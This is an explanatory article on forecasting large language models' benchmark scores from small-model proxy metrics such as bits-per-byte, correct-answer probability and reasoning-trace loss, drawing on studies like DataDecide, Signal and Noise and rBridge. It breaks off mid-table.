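# Proxy metrics and target metrics in forecasting AI model performance

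## What is measured early, what is reported later, and why they differ

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Because training a large model is expensive, developers try out their data and methods on small models and use the results to forecast how a large one will do.

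Developers usually want to forecast a large model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a rule for grading the answers, because that is the number they will publish. Small models often do no better than guessing on those problems, which leaves little to forecast from. So developers commonly measure something else on the small models, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The *target metric* is the quantity they will report for the large model. A *proxy metric* is a different quantity that they measure on small models and use to infer the target metric or a ranking on it.

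### Compute, loss and scaling laws

The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes. Forecasters approximate it as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens comes out at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Loss is the average negative log probability a model gives to the text it should predict, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit per token, and at one quarter the loss is two bits. Per-token losses are hard to compare across models that split text into tokens differently, so researchers often divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes and report bits-per-byte. They can do this for a single answer as well as for a whole corpus. *Establishing Task Scaling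 Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations to complete. A woman has a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right continuation is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again." A model that gave this 42-byte string a probability of 2⁻⁴² would score 1 bit-per-byte, and a model that gave it 2⁻²¹ would score 0.5.

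Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and this is what makes forecasting possible at all. A scaling law is a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts a quantity at larger compute, model size or data size. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, write the law for loss as

L(C) = E + λC^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the lowest that any model could reach on the text. The other term is the part of the loss that more training can remove, and λ and α are constants fitted to the small runs. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks that term by the same proportion, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes that a forecaster can extend. Gadre and colleagues extended such a line to predict the loss of a run that took 300 times as much compute as all the runs used in the fit.

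The small runs usually form a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained by one recipe. Bhagia and colleagues trained sixteen models, at four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths, to forecast the performance of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ladder used less than 1% of the two larger models' combined compute. Delphi is a more recent ladder from the open research project Marin. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), the ladder runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, and a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's loss.

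Practitioners compare models by benchmark results rather than by loss, as Gadre and colleagues point out. Loss is a rough guide to those results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

### Two kinds of benchmark

On some benchmarks the model chooses among given answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, uses the example of a school science question that asks whether Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the four options with letters, and the grader checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the grader computes the probability of each option's text and takes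 the highest. Cloze is easier for a weak model, which may give "iron" a high probability after the question long before it can connect "B" to iron.

On other benchmarks, the model must generate an answer. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems, and the grader checks the final number. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and the grader runs the model's program. When a model gets several attempts, developers report pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k independent attempts.

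Multiple-choice and generated-answer tasks both have a floor, where weak models all get about the same score. The floor is about 25% for questions with four options and about zero for generated answers. Of the fifteen models that Gu and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the weakest eight were near chance in the multiple-choice format but above chance in the cloze format. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that Delphi models stayed at the floor on GSM8K until 10²² FLOPs, only a factor of ten below the largest model in the series. Gadre and colleagues avoided the problem when they forecast benchmark error by keeping only 17 of 46 available tasks, the ones where at least one model of 154 million parameters had already scored at least ten points above chance.

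### How a model can improve while its score stays flat

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the grader uses exact string match, which gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this simple model for exact string match.

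| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token, in bits | Accuracy on ten-token answers | Expected number right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 2.8% | 5.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 11% | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 35% | 70 |
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 82% | 163 |

Between the first row and the third, loss falls by almost half, but accuracy rises only slightly from near zero. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.98, accuracy climbs by 71 percentage points. The accuracy curve bends because the grading rule raises p to the tenth power, not because the model improves abruptly at any point in the table. Equivalently, accuracy equals 2 to the power of −10 times the loss.

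Small test sets make this worse. On 200 problems, a model at 0.50 would get none right about 80% of the time, and a model at 0.60 about 30% of the time. If both score zero, a forecaster can't tell that one is clearly better. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more test problems for two arithmetic tasks, every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the tasks.

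The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but they are not really independent. A model that gets the first digit of a sum wrong has probably made other mistakes too. The formula therefore captures the general shape of the curve but doesn't reliably predict a specific accuracy. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent suddenness it explains, as part of a dispute over "emergent abilities" that goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

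Multiple-choice scoring can also keep a score flat while the model improves. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the score is calculated, starting with the log probability of the right answer, which improves predictably with compute. The grader converts this to a probability, divides it by the total probability of all the listed options, and records a 1 if the right answer has the largest share and a 0 otherwise. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 3% while that of the most likely wrong answer rises from 2% to 4%, the score is 0 both times. If the right answer then reaches 5% and the wrong one stays at 4%, the score becomes 1.

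To forecast accuracy, a forecaster must also predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, and those follow compute much less closely. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for roughly 90% of the questions. When the probability of the right answer was divided by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

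### The four choices open to a forecaster

A developer may want to predict a large model's GSM8K score from a series of small models of increasing size, most of which score near zero.

The developer can measure GSM8K accuracy on the small models anyway and extend any trend. This direct forecast uses no proxy metric, so nothing has to be converted back to accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that direct forecasts consistently did better than forecasts through a proxy. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite on their multiple-choice tasks, where predicting accuracy directly missed by more than 30 points on average and predicting the loss on the right answer first missed by about 4. A direct forecast needs at least some small models that score above the floor.

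The developer can instead measure a proxy metric, such as bits-per-byte on the correct solutions, and infer accuracy from it. A two-stage forecast predicts the proxy metric from compute, then the target metric from the proxy metric. Marin makes its benchmark forecasts for Delphi this way. The second stage is the weak point, because the relation between bits-per-byte and accuracy has to hold for a model nobody has trained yet.

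A proxy metric can also guide decisions without any second stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an "Easy" suite that measures bits-per-byte on the correct answers and a "Main" suite for the published scores. The developers used the Easy suite to choose data in experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The largest model they then trained, with 32 billion parameters, used well over a thousand times as much compute.

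A third possibility is to make the test easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues put part of a worked solution into the prompt. With about half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7% on GSM8K. They then fitted one formula relating the score to both compute and the amount of help, and used it to predict how a large model would score with no help. Accuracy on an easier test is also a proxy metric. But it is accuracy on the same problems, and researchers can gradually reduce the help until they are back to the original test, which they can't do with bits-per-byte.

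Finally, the developer can change the target from GSM8K accuracy to a metric that moves smoothly, such as the probability of the correct answer, and report that for the large model too. I would not class this as a better way of forecasting accuracy, because it no longer forecasts accuracy. A forecast made through a proxy metric can still be checked against the large model's accuracy, but nobody makes that check after a change of target.

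### What has to be settled first

These choices mean little until the target metric is specific enough that two people would measure the same number. Van Adrichem and colleagues define a benchmark as a set of problems, each with a way of grading a solution, together with a protocol that fixes the prompt format and the method of sampling answers. Naming only the problem set is not enough. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama-3 8B on ARC-Challenge, both with 25 worked examples in the prompt. One source used the cloze format and reported 60.2%, while the other used the multiple-choice format and reported 78.6%. The gap between models also depends on the source. Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B score about the same in the first and eleven points apart in the second.

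In the cloze format, longer answers get lower probabilities simply because they are longer, so scoring rules usually correct for length. They may divide the log probability by the number of tokens or characters, or compare the answer's probability with its probability without the question. The choice of correction can change which answer scores highest on the same question.

*OLMES* recommends running both the multiple-choice and cloze formats and reporting the better result. That is sensible for comparing finished models but awkward for forecasting, because the reported format can change partway up a ladder. One 7-billion-parameter model scored at chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in the multiple-choice format until it had seen around 400 billion tokens. After that, multiple choice became the better format. Someone who fits a trend to small models' cloze scores and then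 reports a large model's multiple-choice score has used the cloze score as a proxy metric, possibly without noticing. Bhagia and colleagues used the cloze format for both small and large models.

The forecaster also has to say which version of the model the score belongs to. A base model has been through only pretraining, which is training on a large body of text. Developers usually then post-train it to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, and this can change its scores a good deal. The Delphi models are all base models. Even "base" can be ambiguous when pretraining has more than one stage. Bhagia and colleagues forecast how their two large models would score after the first stage of pretraining and before the second.

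### Forecasting a number and forecasting an order

The last thing to settle is the forecast's purpose. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large run wants to know roughly what the model will score, as does a safety team trying to anticipate when models will acquire a dangerous ability. A developer choosing between two training corpora only needs to know which is better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well small models predict the best training data for larger ones, uses a different measure for each purpose.

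For the number there is prediction error, the gap between the forecast and the observed value of the target metric. It comes in an absolute and a relative form:

absolute error = |predicted − actual|

relative error = |predicted − actual| / actual × 100%

For the order there is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of options that the forecast puts in the right order. If P is the set of all pairs (A, B), y the observed scores and ŷ the forecast ones, then

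decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

where the sum runs over all pairs and the bracket counts 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they don't. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

The method with the lower prediction error can be worse at ranking the options. Suppose a large model would score 60 if trained on corpus A and 55 if trained on corpus B. One method forecasts 50 for A and 45 for B, missing by ten points each time but ranking the corpora correctly. Another forecasts 57 for A and 58 for B, missing by only three points each time but ranking B above A. A developer who chose the second method for its lower prediction error would train the worse model.

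This happens because an error common to both forecasts cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The ten-point misses cancelled because they were in the same direction, while the three-point misses were in opposite directions and did not. Small errors guarantee the right order only if each is less than half the true gap, or 2.5 points here. Good corpora can differ by less than five points, in which case the errors must be smaller still. Magnusson and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a single recipe could vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to two points, so they define the true winner by an average over three runs.

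Decision accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two options. It counts a wrong choice between scores of 60 and 59.9 as heavily as one between 60 and 40, though only the second mistake would matter to the developer.

A forecaster can rank corpora by a proxy metric such as bits-per-byte as long as the corpus with the better proxy score usually has the better accuracy. To predict the accuracy itself, the forecaster must convert bits-per-byte into accuracy, and any error in that conversion affects the forecast.

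On two math benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues could not reliably predict even how the corpora would rank. When they used the larger models' accuracy to decide which corpus was better, their small models did hardly better than chance with any proxy metric they tried. When they used the probability the larger models gave to the correct answer instead, decision accuracy rose above 80%. They left it to future work to determine whether changing the target metric can be justified. A developer who wants to know whether the large model will solve the problems correctly would need a reason to accept a forecast of this probability in place of accuracy.

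## Proxies made from the probability of the right answer

Accuracy in the cloze format depends only on which option has the highest probability. Several proxy metrics use the rest of the information in the options' probabilities, and they require nothing that the grader hasn't already computed.

### Five measures from the same probabilities

P(c) is the probability a model gives to the text of option c after reading the question, and c* is the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues compare five measures and average each over all the questions in a benchmark.

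| Measure | Score on one question |
|---|---|
| Correct probability | P(c*) |
| Total probability | Σ P(c), summed over all listed options |
| Correct share | P(c*) / Σ P(c) |
| Margin | P(c*) minus the largest P(c) among the wrong options |
| Accuracy | 1 if P(c*) is the largest, otherwise 0 |

Correct probability depends only on the right answer. Total probability would stay the same if someone marked a different option as correct. Correct share, margin and accuracy can all get worse when a wrong answer gains probability, and the probabilities of wrong answers follow compute less closely than any other part of these metrics.

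### Length and bits-per-byte

The usual correction for an answer's length averages on a logarithmic scale. For an answer of n characters, it replaces P(c) with

P(c)^(1/n)

which is the geometric mean probability per character. Developers can use the number of tokens for n instead, but then the result depends on how the tokenizer happens to split the answer. Magnusson and colleagues found similar trends whichever correction they used, and the per-character version did best on most tasks. Their list of definitions shows P(c) simply divided by the number of characters. Taken literally, that would push long answers down even further, so it is best read as shorthand for the logarithmic version.

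Bits-per-byte expresses the same quantity as a loss:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ P(c*) / number of bytes in c*

In plain English text each character takes one byte. An answer at 0.5 bits-per-byte therefore has a mean probability per character of 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. For a whole corpus, the calculation usually starts from the loss per token in natural logarithms. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

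bits-per-byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

If a tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and the loss is 2.77 nats per token, the loss in bits per byte is 0.25 × 2.77 / 0.693, or about 1.

Correct probability and bits-per-byte always rank models the same way on a single answer, but their averages over a benchmark can rank them differently. Suppose model A has a mean probability per character of 0.9 on one answer and 0.3 on another, while model B has 0.55 on both. A has the higher average probability, 0.60 against 0.55, but B has the better (lower) bits-per-byte, 0.86 against 0.94, because the logarithm gives A a large loss on the second answer.

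### One question worked through

Take the question "Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?" and suppose a small model gives the four options these probabilities.

| Option | Characters | Probability | Bits | Bits per character | Probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide (right) | 14 | 1/128 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| oxygen | 6 | 1/64 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| nitrogen | 8 | 1/256 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
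| helium | 6 | 1/4096 | 12 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

The measures then come out as follows.

| Measure | Whole answers | Per character |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.0078 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 0.0276 | 1.96 |
| Correct share | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Margin | −0.0078 | +0.21 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |

The model gets the question right only with a length correction, because the wrong answer "oxygen" is short and otherwise scores higher than the right one. The per-character values add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities, but developers can still use them to compare models. Bits-per-byte for the right answer is 0.50.

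Suppose that a model trained on different data doubles the probability of "carbon dioxide" to 1/64, quadruples that of "oxygen" to 1/16, and leaves the other two unchanged. Correct probability doubles, total probability triples to 0.082, and bits-per-byte improves to 0.43. But the correct share of the whole answers falls from 0.28 to 0.19, and the margin falls from −0.008 to −0.047. Accuracy doesn't change under either scoring rule. The new model is more likely to name a gas after a question about plants, but worse at distinguishing the right gas from the wrong one.

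### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

A developer who uses small models to choose a training corpus rarely finds out whether the choice was right, because that would require training a second large model on the rejected corpus. To make such comparisons, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Some of the corpora are well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are variants made by removing code, filtering for quality in different ways, or mixing two collections in different proportions. Earlier suites of this kind had covered two or six corpora.

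Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which is 15 billion tokens for a 150-million-parameter model and 100 billion for a 1-billion-parameter model. The target metric was the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy in the cloze format on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two versions of ARC.

The simplest forecasting method is to train one small model on each corpus, rank the corpora by the models' scores, and assume that the order will hold for larger models. With 150-million-parameter models, this method ordered about 80% of the corpus pairs correctly (about 240 of 300). Each small run took about 2% of the compute of a 1B run. Decision accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. It made no difference whether the compute went into a small model trained to the end or a larger one stopped early.

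The compute needed varied widely by benchmark. Small models could rank corpora on ARC Easy with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while HellaSwag needed much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained 1B models did better than chance.

### Why fitting a curve did not help

Ranking at one size has an obvious weakness. If corpus A is ahead at 150 million parameters but corpus B improves faster and overtakes it before 1 billion, a single size can't reveal that. A scaling law fitted to several sizes could. Magnusson and colleagues therefore fitted a two-stage forecast for each corpus. The first stage was a scaling law for the loss on the right answers, and the second converted that loss, L, to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

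Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

where a, b, k and L₀ are fitted constants. They tried eight variants. Some dropped the irreducible loss, replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, or went from compute to accuracy in one step. Others left out early checkpoints when fitting the second formula, or added an artificial point that fixed accuracy at 100% when loss is zero. None gave better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same total compute.

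The five best variants had average errors of 2.6 to 3.2 points when fitted to every size below 1B. Errors of that size are reasonable for predicting a score but too large for ranking corpora that differ by a point or two. The version with separate terms for parameters and tokens was off by 65 points, probably because every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which made it impossible to separate the two effects.

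The good result at a single size suggests that few corpora meaningfully overtake one another between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The fitted curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise in the scores. Fitting a curve also extrapolates the noise in the small runs and requires training models at every size used in the fit. Comparing corpora at a single size may not work as well when the target model is much larger, because a corpus that improves faster has more room to catch up.

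A developer whose forecast gets 80% of pairs right may still pick a bad corpus. A forecast that put the worst of the 25 corpora first and the other 24 in perfect order would get only 24 of 300 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much regret a published agreement statistic allows, where regret is the gap between the chosen option and the best one. Decision accuracy did not guarantee a corpus within one point of the best at any of the ten model sizes up to 150 million parameters. This calculation assumes the worst ranking consistent with the statistic, which few real experiments would produce, so it doesn't estimate how much developers actually lose. To measure that, they need to report regret alongside decision accuracy.

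### Where the probability of the right answer helps

Magnusson and colleagues then kept the 1B models' accuracy as the target and changed only what they measured on the small models. On five of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks, correct probability and total probability were better proxies than accuracy at small sizes. On the other five, all the measures performed about equally well and improved together as compute grew.

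On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, likelihood measures reached a decision accuracy above 80% with only 0.01% of the target compute, about what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. On the benchmarks with the largest gains, decision accuracy then stayed flat as the small models grew. Accuracy, correct share and margin gave lower decision accuracy at first and caught up only as the models approached the target size.

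In the last tenfold of compute, which in this experiment covers the models with 530 and 750 million parameters, these three measures tended to overtake correct probability and total probability, which sometimes got worse. Accuracy at a nearby size is almost the target metric, so little can go wrong with using it as a proxy once the models score above chance.

The example of the four gases suggests why the likelihood measures stop improving. Magnusson and colleagues think that total probability may show how much a model has seen of a benchmark's subject, since even the wrong options are usually on topic. This exposure may account for most of the measurable differences among very weak models. The accuracy of stronger models depends more on telling the options apart, which a measure that leaves out the wrong options can't detect.

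The change is larger for code. HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, list no wrong answers, so total probability, correct share and margin don't apply. But each task comes with a correct program, and a small model gives that program some probability even when it can't write a working one. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by this probability instead of by how many tasks the small models solved, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. The target was still the share of tasks that the 1B models solved.

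The same substitution did not help on the two math benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva MATH. One possible reason is that the 1B models were so weak at math that their ranking was mostly luck, in which case no proxy metric could predict it. Another is that the probability of a reference solution is a poor predictor of whether a model will reach the right final number with its own solution. The developer would need a larger target model or more seeds in the first case, and a different proxy in the second.

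### Noise and spread

A small experiment can rank two corpora only if the difference between them is larger than the random variation in their scores. Magnusson and colleagues measured both on their 150M models, defining noise as the standard deviation across seeds, averaged over corpora, and spread as the standard deviation of the corpora's mean scores. MMLU was easy to predict because its noise was low, and ARC Easy because its spread was wide. Where correct probability gave better decisions than accuracy, it often had a wider spread or less noise.

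A simple model shows how much each matters. Suppose that the corpora's true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, that each small run adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and that the true order is the same at the target size. Then the expected decision accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(s/σ) / π

with the angle in radians. If spread equals noise, the forecast gets 75% of pairs right. A spread of twice the noise gives 85%, and it takes about six times the noise to reach 95%. A ratio of only 1.4 is enough for 80%. Real results will be lower, because true orders do change with size and the target scores have noise of their own.

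Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this idea into a test that developers can apply to any benchmark. They define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of similarly sized models, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, the copies saved during training, also divided by the mean:

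signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest − lowest) / mean] / [standard deviation over final checkpoints / mean]

Using checkpoints instead of repeated training runs saves compute. To test whether checkpoints are a good substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1B models that differed only in their random starting point and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between those runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

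Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. For example, among open models of about 1.5 billion parameters, scores were slightly more spread out on ARC Challenge than on HellaSwag but about four times as noisy, so ARC Challenge had a ratio of 9, compared with 40 for HellaSwag.

The ratio also depends on model size. HellaSwag's fell to 8 among models of about 32 billion parameters, as their scores bunched together near the top. Minerva MATH's rose from 2 to 10 over the same range, making it one of the best benchmarks for large experiments even though it is useless for small ones.

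Heineman and colleagues then replaced each benchmark's usual score (accuracy, exact match or pass@1) with bits-per-byte on the right answers. The results below are signal-to-noise ratios for 1-billion-parameter models and decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
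|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 48% | 62% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |

*Signal and Noise* calculates decision accuracy using the same measure for small and large models. The last column therefore shows how well small models' bits-per-byte predicts the ranking of large models by bits-per-byte, not by accuracy. A developer who intends to report accuracy can't take the 77% for GSM8K as a reason to use bits-per-byte, since likelihood failed to predict the accuracy ranking on that benchmark.

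Noise in the 1B models' accuracy can't fully explain why the math rankings failed. GSM8K does have the lowest ratio in its column of the table. But MBPP's ratio is almost the same as Minerva MATH's, and likelihood predicted the accuracy ranking on MBPP but not on Minerva MATH.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee that corpora will keep the same order at a larger model size. On BoolQ, bits-per-byte has one of the highest ratios in the table but orders only 62% of pairs correctly. The ratio shows how reliably a measure separates models of one size, and corpora that are well separated at 150 million parameters can be just as well separated at 1 billion but in a different order.

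Heineman and colleagues also found ways to reduce noise without changing the measure. Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On MMLU, keeping only the 16 subjects with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though this discarded most of the questions. Some of the dropped subjects may have been bad tests. Of 20 subjects known to have errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

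### How developers use these measures

The Allen Institute for AI, where most of the researchers behind both studies work, built the findings into its development process. To decide which benchmarks to use at which size for *Olmo 3*, the institute scored 25 small ladder models and 70 open models that ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, and looked for where each benchmark starts and stops separating models. It put tasks with a reference answer into the Easy suite. The institute dropped BoolQ because models kept swinging between the more common answer and the less common one. It also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could.

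The developers relied on the Easy suite most heavily when they chose how much of each kind of text to train on. They trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mixture of sources. For each task, they fitted a regression that predicts bits-per-byte from the proportions in the mixture. Then they searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average bits-per-byte across tasks, while limiting how often any source could repeat.

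One of these small runs takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the final 32-billion-parameter model took about two million times as much. Magnusson and colleagues had tested likelihood measures over a factor of about ten thousand in compute. *Olmo 3* reports that the chosen mixture gave better benchmark results than the natural proportions of the sources. But testing whether it was the best choice at full size would have required training more 32B models on rejected mixtures, which is the expense that small experiments are supposed to avoid.

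Other groups often use loss on ordinary text instead. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters to compare repeating a limited corpus with paraphrasing it. They judged the runs mainly by loss on held-out documents and used benchmarks to confirm that lower loss brought better scores. *Byte Language Models* reports bits-per-byte on 18,523 held-out documents, a set that the Olmo 3 developers had also used. Loss on general text suits comparisons of training methods that should help with everything. It is less informative when the training corpora differ in subject, since adding code may improve HumanEval scores without lowering loss on the average web page.

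How developers train the small models matters as well as what they measure. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, finds that small models rank corpora more like large models do when the small models are trained with a lower learning rate (the size of each training update) than usual. This held for nearly every measure, including individual benchmarks. With standard learning rates, a team that tested only its top few corpora on a large model could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best corpus would have given. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate for each model size by a standard formula, so a 150M model may be able to do better than their 80%.

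### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on the kind of task and on how far the small models are from the target. The table is for a developer who wants to rank corpora by the large model's accuracy.

| Task | More than tenfold below the target's compute | Within tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Correct probability per character, or bits-per-byte on the right answer | Accuracy, in the format the developer will report |
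| Code with a reference program | Bits-per-byte on the program | Share of tasks solved, if the corpora differ by clearly more than the noise; otherwise bits-per-byte |
| Math with a final number | None of these measures | Accuracy, if the small models are off the floor |
| Yes-or-no questions such as BoolQ | Leave the benchmark out | Accuracy, averaged over seeds and checkpoints |

Measures that use an expert's worked solution are better candidates for forecasting math performance from far less compute than the target uses. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that they reach a decision accuracy above 85% on the DataDecide corpora at 0.001% of the target compute.

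The tenfold boundary comes from a single experiment with a 1B target, and it shouldn't be expected to be the same for a model a thousand times larger. A developer can look for the boundary directly by training small models on a few corpora, with two or three seeds for each, and comparing the spread in accuracy across corpora with the noise across seeds. If the spread is less than about 1.4 times the noise, accuracy can't be expected to rank even 80% of pairs of corpora correctly, and a likelihood measure is worth trying. The developer should then train models on two or three of the same corpora at an intermediate size where accuracy is above chance. If the ranking by accuracy at that size differs from the ranking by likelihood at the small size, the likelihood measure is the wrong proxy for that task, even if it has little noise.

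## Proxies made from worked solutions and from other benchmarks

A model that can't yet solve a hard problem may still predict the steps of a worked solution well. Several recent proxy metrics for reasoning tasks therefore measure how well a small model predicts each step, instead of its loss on ordinary text or the probability it gives to the final answer.

### Why the usual measures fall short on reasoning

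Most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with reasoning. Almost any model can predict a comma or the word "the", and getting better at the few tokens that depend on a calculation barely lowers the average loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Arkil Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text and compared that ranking with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks. The average Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.36. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two rankings with that correlation agree on which model is better in about 62% of pairs.

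The probability a model assigns to the right answer has a different weakness. The answer to a competition problem may be a bare number such as 204, and a model that hasn't done the calculation is unlikely to give 204 much more probability than other numbers, even if it is good at mathematics.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, add that small models perform poorly on text that differs from their training data, as answer keys often do. They tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through training. Its loss fell smoothly on benchmarks whose reference answers it could predict fairly well, but on the others the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Even stock phrases such as "Final Answer:", which an earlier method had left in its reference solutions, made the measure worse.

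### rBridge

Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the benchmark's own answer with a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a much stronger model writes to reach its answer. The small model reads the problem and the trace without generating any text, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each token of the trace. Across five benchmarks, the small model's loss was about 75% lower on the traces than on the benchmarks' own answers.

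Their method, rBridge, also weights each token by how confident the stronger model was in it:

rBridge loss for token i = −log p(tokenᵢ) × wᵢ

Here p is the small model's probability and wᵢ is the stronger model's probability for the same token, rescaled so that the lowest weight is 0 and the highest is 1. Because the two models may split text differently, Koh and colleagues assign the stronger model's probabilities to individual letters and average them over each of the small model's tokens. The idea is that a strong model will give probabilities near 1 to steps that the problem requires and lower probabilities to wording or layout. But it will also give probabilities near 1 to tokens that grammar requires, so the weights are only a rough guide to which tokens matter.

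Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the 25 DataDecide corpora, with small models of 4 to 98 million parameters and a target model of about 1 billion. The target metric was accuracy on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. rBridge ordered 80.8% of pairs of corpora correctly and used at least 100 times less compute than the best of five older measures to reach the same decision accuracy. They left out harder benchmarks such as MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, because scores at this scale are too noisy.

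A second experiment compared a 1B model with a 13B model at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens of the same data. For each measure on the small model, a curve was fitted to predict the large model's score. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the large model's score that the curve accounts for.

| Benchmark | Small model's score | Loss on the benchmark's answer | Loss on the trace | rBridge |
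|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
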